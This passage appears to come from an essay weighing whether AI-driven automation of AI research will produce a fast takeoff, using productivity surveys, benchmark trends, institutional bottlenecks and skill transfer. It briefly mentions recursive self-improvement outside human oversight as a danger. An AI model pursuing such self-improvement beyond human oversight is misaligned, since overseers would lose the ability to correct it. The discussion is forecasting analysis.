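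Self-reports need to be treated with caution. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the loop sustains itself if each extra point on Epoch's index raises research productivity by at least 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was still in doubt. In a spring 2026 survey, Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold speed-up, which is about 9 per cent a point over those 16 points, even if they weren't overestimating. The newer figure, a twelvefold speed-up, would be 17 per cent a point, which is above the threshold. But that figure covers only labour, and on Cotra's assumption about experiments it raises total research effort only about 3.5 times, or 8 per cent a point. The models behind it probably also score higher than Opus 4.8, which would lower the gain per point further. On these numbers,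 AI is speeding up research a lot but not yet enough to sustain its own acceleration. That could change, because Cunningham and colleagues think the effect per point is growing.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running comment thread, the blogger nostalgebraist questions whether AI agents doing research caused Anthropic's acceleration. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Nobody credited AI agents then, because they weren't good enough. Anthropic's rate of improvement rose by about the same amount in late 2025, so it may simply have got the same benefit from reinforcement learning a year later. After both increases, progress continued at a roughly constant rate, whereas a strong feedback loop would keep accelerating it.

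Epoch AI found a similar pattern across the industry. Progress on three of its four measures of ability sped up at about the time reasoning models appeared, but progress on the fourth, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, did not. Models get only five attempts and no outside tools on this fourth measure, and Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on such conditions. In this small example, the training that produced the acceleration didn't carry over to every kind of task.

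METR had access to evidence that nostalgebraist didn't, and it still concluded that AI was the main reason for the continuing pace. Its conclusion is some evidence for that claim, but readers can't check the reasoning. Publishing the growth in algorithmic efficiency and the compute that AI researchers use would be more informative than another survey of how productive the staff feel.

### Institutions as the limit

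Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan accept much of this in their November 2026 essay "The missing quadrant in responses to AI". They call AI transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But they don't assume that this leads to superintelligence, and they expect the speed at which AI changes the world to depend more on people and organisations than on the models' abilities.

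Simple arithmetic supports them in many fields. Suppose a new drug takes two years of thinking and eight years of trials and approval. If AI makes the thinking ten times faster, the drug takes 8.2 years instead of ten. For the drug to arrive much sooner, regulators would have to change how they approve drugs, which is the kind of institutional reform the essay recommends.

Current evidence also points to a slower takeoff. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. Politics can also slow the supply of compute. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

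Slow adoption limits the benefits of AI more reliably than the dangers. A hospital has to retrain its staff before it gains much from a better model, while a criminal who uses one to break into the hospital's computers doesn't need anyone's approval. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan seem aware of this, since they call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. A laboratory could also get far ahead of the rest of the world before the effects show up in economic statistics. Kaplan argues that laboratories must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, because nobody is sure how to align such systems. Slow adoption by customers doesn't limit research in this way.

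### Broad and weak transfer

The same speed-up in AI research would lead to very different takeoffs depending on how far AI's skills carry over to other work. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish *narrow* abilities, which help to improve algorithms, from *broad* ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. The loop in which AI speeds up AI research needs only the narrow abilities.

| | If skills transfer broadly | If skills transfer weakly |
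|---|---|---|
| AI research | Speeds up | Speeds up |
| Mathematics and software | Improve at once | Improve soon, because computers can check the work |
| Drug research | Improves almost as fast, apart from experiments and trials | Needs its own data and practice |
| Household robots | Need little new practice | Need new recordings for each kind of task |
| Main limit on speed | Compute and the value of $r$ | Feedback from each field |

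If training gains transfer broadly across subjects, forecasters can reasonably treat AI's ability as one number, and a high $r$ would mean superhuman ability in most intellectual work within a few years or less. If transfer is weak, the same $r$ could produce a system that is exceptional at algorithms and mathematics but ordinary at running a business. The small reinforcement learning experiments, in which gains carried over to some subjects but not others, suggest a takeoff between these two cases.

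Even with weak transfer, a better learning method would speed up progress somewhat wherever a laboratory has data to train on. Suppose a new skill takes 12 months of research and 12 months of practice in the real world. If research became ten times as fast and practice did not speed up, the total would fall from 24 months to 13.2, so the skill would still take more than half as long as before.

If the faster research also found a more sample-efficient algorithm, one that needed a tenth of the practice, the new skill would take 2.4 months to learn. Byrnes expects such an algorithm to exist, and Cunningham and colleagues think that a narrow system might find one while trying to improve its test scores. Reed would answer that even a tenth of the practice has to happen in the world, with real customers or patients, and that somebody has to let the AI do it.
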